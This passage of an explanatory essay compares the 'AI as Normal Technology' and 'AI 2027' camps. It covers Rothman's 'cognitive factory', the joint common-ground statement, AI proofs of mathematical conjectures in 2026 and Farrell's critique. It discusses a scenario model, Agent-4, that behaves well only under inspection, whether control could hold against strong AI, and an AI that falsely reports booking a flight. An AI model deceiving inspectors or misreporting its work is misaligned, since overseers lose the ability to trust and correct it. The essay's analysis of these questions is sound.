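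Rothman conveys the general idea but blurs some details. He lists keeping people in the loop on important tasks as one of the paper's sensible proposals. Narayanan and Kapoor favour human oversight, but they see only a very limited role for having a person approve every decision. They expect that either the person will approve decisions without really reviewing them, or the company will lose business to a rival with fewer checks.

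He also explains "formal verification" too loosely. The term means a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. A proof can show that a payment program will never send more than £1,000 without a second signature, whatever instructions it receives, while testing shows only that the program worked in the cases tried. The proof guarantees only what the specification states, and nobody knows how to write down "do no harm" with that precision or prove it of a large language model. But engineers can verify the much simpler program that stands between the model and the bank. This suits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach because the guarantee holds whether or not the model has good aims.

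The essay's comparison with nuclear power also needs qualifying. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to the more common comparison with nuclear weapons, but they apply it to accidents with otherwise harmless AI products. Countries did not race to build reactors as they had raced to build bombs, because the harm from an unsafe reactor fell on people nearby, who objected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar backlash to restrain careless uses of AI. This is plausible when a car hits someone in the street, but less so when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people or nobody can trace it to an AI system.

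Rothman is right to point out that the nuclear comparison, like the rest of the paper, leaves out military AI. This is a large gap. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that the factors that ordinarily slow diffusion hardly work in armed forces. Sullivan accepts that civilian institutions are adopting AI slowly. But a company that rushes out a bad product faces lawsuits and loses customers, while taxpayers, soldiers and civilians bear the consequences when a military system fails. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find the mistakes.

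The Pentagon's AI strategy describes adoption as a race in which "speed wins", and tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". According to Sullivan, Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza raised the number from 50 a year to 100 a day. Outsiders can't establish how accurate the systems were. If Sullivan is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest on the rivalry between two armed states, which drives much of the scenario in "AI 2027".

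### Narayanan's position in 2026

Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. He said it is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one through recursive self-improvement. He thought researchers should take that possibility seriously, although he was not "particularly losing sleep over it". He also argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He said jobs would change radically, and he urged his audience to build skills that complement AI instead of rushing to get rich before their work loses its value.

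The condition changes the emphasis of the argument. In 2025 the argument was supposed to hold under any acceleration in AI methods, but Narayanan now allows that one kind of acceleration might make the future effects of AI very different from the past ones. He keeps his main point, since he still expects a laboratory breakthrough to take time to reach the rest of the economy. But it is unclear what would count as a discontinuity. The AI Futures Project expects a steep rise without a jump, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. On a strict reading, such a rise would not count against Narayanan's framework even if it transformed the world in two years. His condition would be easier to test if he specified how fast a change must be to count as a discontinuity.

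## Rothman's proposed shared view and the response from both camps

Rothman ends his essay by describing a workplace that uses AI as a "cognitive factory", an idea he hopes people can act on without first deciding which forecast to believe. Workers steer the machines, someone vets each upgrade before it goes into use, and people stay accountable for what the machines do. Unlike aligning a superintelligence, building such a workplace is something a hospital manager or a headteacher could start tomorrow.

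Rothman's factory resembles the safety engineering in Narayanan and Kapoor's paper and matches what they expect jobs to become. Three weeks before the essay appeared, Kapoor debated Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the debate, reports that Kapoor expected people to keep monitoring and checking AI systems. Lifland thought they would do so only briefly, until AI became better at the monitoring too. He could accept Rothman's factory as a description of the next few years, but he would expect AI to replace its workers after that.

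"AI 2027" poses a harder problem because its danger begins in the research department, while Rothman's vetting takes place before a machine reaches the factory floor. OpenBrain sells versions of its earlier models but keeps Agent-4 inside the company to do research and guard its computers. The rule could be stretched to count a company's internal use of its own models, so that OpenBrain would have to vet Agent-4 before letting it design a successor. But vetting helps only if inspectors can tell an honest machine from one that behaves well under inspection, and OpenBrain's inspectors can't do this for most of the story.

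Accountability has a similar limit. It makes people careful in advance, and it makes them change the rules after an accident. Real factories became safer partly because of such changes. After the Triangle Shirtwaist fire killed 146 garment workers in New York in 1911, the state passed a series of new safety laws. People couldn't make such changes after the race ending of "AI 2027", because no one survives it.

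### The argument between the camps

Neither camp seems to have replied to Rothman's proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor listed the essay as press coverage in the reading list at the end of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published on 9 September 2025, and wrote that Rothman "contrasted" the two texts. No other public comment on it from them or from Kokotajlo has been found. Over the following months, the two camps addressed each other instead, though much of what they wrote bears on whether a shared view is possible.

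The AI Futures Project had published "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology" that summer. The post is in the group's name, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to Scott Alexander. He wrote that circumstances had cast the two teams as "foils", and guessed they were perhaps 75 per cent allies. He thought their biggest disagreement was over recursive self-improvement, which his group expected to begin within two to ten years. He was surprised to find it "something of a sideshow" in the Princeton paper.

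Alexander also thought Narayanan and Kapoor had studied the wrong adopters. They drew their evidence of slow diffusion from cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, while he expected the boldest users to set the pace of adoption. Two days before he started writing, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. X briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

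The two camps disagreed about how doctors were already using AI, as well as how they would use it in 2035. Alexander, a psychiatrist, cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and thought the figure matched what he saw among his colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The figures may differ because the surveys asked different questions.

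Alexander's example of doctors using ChatGPT also complicates Rothman's proposal. A hospital can vet every system it buys, but a doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT on her own phone bypasses that vetting. She remains accountable to her patient, so that part of Rothman's factory comparison still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this accountability when they cite malpractice law and professional codes as reasons to expect doctors to be careful.

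But slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters for an intelligence explosion. Alexander named AI companies, governments and armed forces as the groups whose use of AI drives the scenario. The companies know their own models better than anyone and face little regulation, so they can put a new model to work on research with little delay. This is his best point against the argument from diffusion. It shows that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't stop the companies from attempting the research, though not that the research would succeed.

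He accepted control as a safeguard for early systems because it allows time to find something better. For later ones, he compared ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password and a spam filter will stop most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy, and passwords don't help with that. The comparison is apt if an AI system has become a capable adversary with its own aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, so the comparison helps explain the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

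Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the September guide that Alexander's post "mostly talks past us", and declined to go through it point by point. Alexander treated self-improvement as the crux, but they did not, because they thought a better-designed AI would still face obstacles outside itself. Their clearest example of misunderstanding was forecasting. Alexander had argued that evolution on the African savanna had no reason to make people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had been writing about trained teams with computers, and asked whether he thought they expected a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections.

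The complaint about the savanna was fair, but Alexander had also made an argument about tools. Forecasting has improved greatly since the 1980s, when researchers first measured it properly, and anyone who had declared a limit then would have set it too low. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant a fixed limit, because better polls and training move it. This makes their prediction harder to test, because if people may use AI as one of their tools, the test compares an AI with a team that has the same AI.

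They also conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI companies achieved recursive self-improvement. So recursive self-improvement matters more to them than their answer to Alexander suggests.

### The case against a middle position

Many readers had tried to place themselves somewhere between the two texts. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in the guide that these readers might end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because the texts differ on how technology causes social change. A reader might accept from "AI 2027" that AI will soon do every mental job better than people, and from the Princeton paper that companies will need decades to reorganise around it. Reorganising a company is itself mental work, so this reader would have to explain why the AI can't do it. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are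 wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

They added that anyone looking for a moderate position could adopt theirs. They compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their paper, and they expect larger effects on work than most economists who study the question do. They wrote that only people in Silicon Valley would call this scepticism.

But elsewhere in the same guide they make room for a middle position. They explain that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. For example, someone could hold a position between the two texts by expecting slow economic change but doubting that control will work. Rothman's factory avoids the objection for a different reason, which is that it is a set of practices that people with incompatible forecasts can follow. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less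 agree, since they wrote that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs.

### The joint statement

Two months later the camps published a piece on some of their common ground. It grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, looked for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then gathered a larger group and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with them. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen rewrote it until each was willing to sign it.

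The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Asterisk Magazine*'s newsletter on 12 November. It is the closest thing so far to the expert consensus that Rothman had complained was missing. Most of its eleven points come with a disagreement.

| Subject | What all five accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
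| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology, and automating one part of research leaves another part as the bottleneck | Whether it stops being normal a little before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI within a decade | Life would not be normal at all | Whether a laboratory could build it without slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much a high score reveals about real work |
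| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether control would hold against strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Today's AI must not run them on its own | Whether AI might safely do so later |
| Secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion at all |

They also agreed that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost in the website, book nothing and then report success.

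The statement is more specific on policy than Rothman's factory. The five want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to understand what they are told. Their demand for openness about an intelligence explosion also covers the research department, which Rothman's factory leaves out. If companies must quickly disclose new abilities and safety incidents, outsiders have some chance of learning about an Agent-4 before a committee votes on it.

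The two sides agreed on what would follow from strong AGI but not on whether to expect it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen thought it would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. The agreement is still useful because Kapoor and Narayanan committed themselves to a test. They wrote that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade, the normal technology view will have failed or lost its usefulness.

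### A forecast about discovery

One of the shared forecasts already looks doubtful. All five expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, people would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science".

On 6 November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that take a long string of bits, each 0 or 1, and always give a number between 0 and 1. A formula's degree is the largest number of bits it multiplies together. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a formula's value varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence on it. The guaranteed size of that influence depends on the degree and on how much the value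 varies, but not on the length of the string.

This matters for quantum computing because such a formula gives the probability that a quantum computer answers yes to a question about the string. If the quantum computer reads the string *T* times, the formula's degree is at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, work out what remains of the formula, and repeat until the remaining bits hardly affect the answer. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

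PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) added that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. He thought people would very likely have found one themselves, given some more years.

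Whether the forecast has failed depends on the word "independently", which the five did not define. Nearly every human proof builds on other mathematicians' work, as this one does, so the word can't mean working without other people's ideas. If it means finding the answer without a person supplying the key steps, AI seems to have done so more than two years early. If it also means choosing the question, the proof doesn't qualify, because Aaronson and Ambainis chose the question and PSI's staff decided what to work on next. Universities draw a similar line. A doctoral student who solves a problem set by a supervisor has made a discovery but is not yet considered an independent researcher.

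A defender of the forecast could also reply that mathematics should not count as science here. The five were pessimistic mainly because AI makes occasional wild errors in the real world. In mathematics, Lean catches the errors, so a system can fail many times and still produce a valid proof. The five had predicted that AI would be useful where people can check its work. A proof is therefore weak evidence about chemistry or medicine, where checking a result may take a year of laboratory work.

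It would be harder to call the proof a fluke. A month earlier OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results. When Aaronson (2026) wrote about them the next day, people had understood hardly any of the proofs. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on for many years. She found the paper horribly written, but its central construction was new to her, and she called it "alien craziness". By 25 November, when Aaronson (2026) published *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, AI had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI had determined the exact exponent that governs how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

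So in mathematics, the forecast has failed as most people would read it. Kokotajlo's side had "only barely" accepted the group of forecasts that included it. Narayanan and Kapoor had told readers in September 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't count against their thesis, but they did sign a forecast about ability, and AI has exceeded it. People who disagree about almost everything else can still share a mistake, which is a reason to want more support for a consensus than both camps' agreement.

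### Farrell's objection

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the argument between these two texts leaves out much of what matters. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), he wrote that it centres on "speed and shoggoths", meaning how soon AI will have large effects and whether it will turn on us. Shoggoths are monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters, and AI engineers borrowed the name for language models. Farrell would rather ask how AI changes the relations between people.

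Farrell proposes treating AI as a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies. Each summarizes more detail than any person could take in. A price summarizes what thousands of producers know about their costs, and an official category summarizes the circumstances of thousands of families. A language model does something similar with an enormous body of writing. Farrell insists that this view is not a compromise between the two camps, because it starts from different premises, though he finds it easier to reach from the normal technology view.

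*AI as Social Technology*, a fuller version published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, explains that condensing information always loses some of it, and that the loss falls unevenly. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it tends to do worse on rare cases and on people who seldom appear in its training text. This problem doesn't require superintelligence or even rapid change. For example, if a benefits office used such a model to sort applications, the official form would already leave out whatever didn't fit its boxes, and the model might then misread the unusual families that the form had described badly.

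Rothman's factory is open to the same criticism. He wants people to steer the machines but doesn't settle which people. The benefits office could vet its model, keep a clerk in charge and hold the clerk accountable without giving the families any say in what counted as a good result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large and unpredictable social effects, but Farrell notes that as computer scientists they have few specific arguments about what those effects will be. He thinks social scientists should supply those arguments, but admits that his own disciplines aren't ready to do so.

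Farrell's case against "AI 2027" is weaker. He traces its central ideas to science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge, who predicted in 1993 that superhuman machines would soon end the human era. An idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, and a critic still has to address the scenario's estimates of research speed directly. Farrell concedes that anyone convinced by those estimates will see the social effects he studies as "irrelevant froth".
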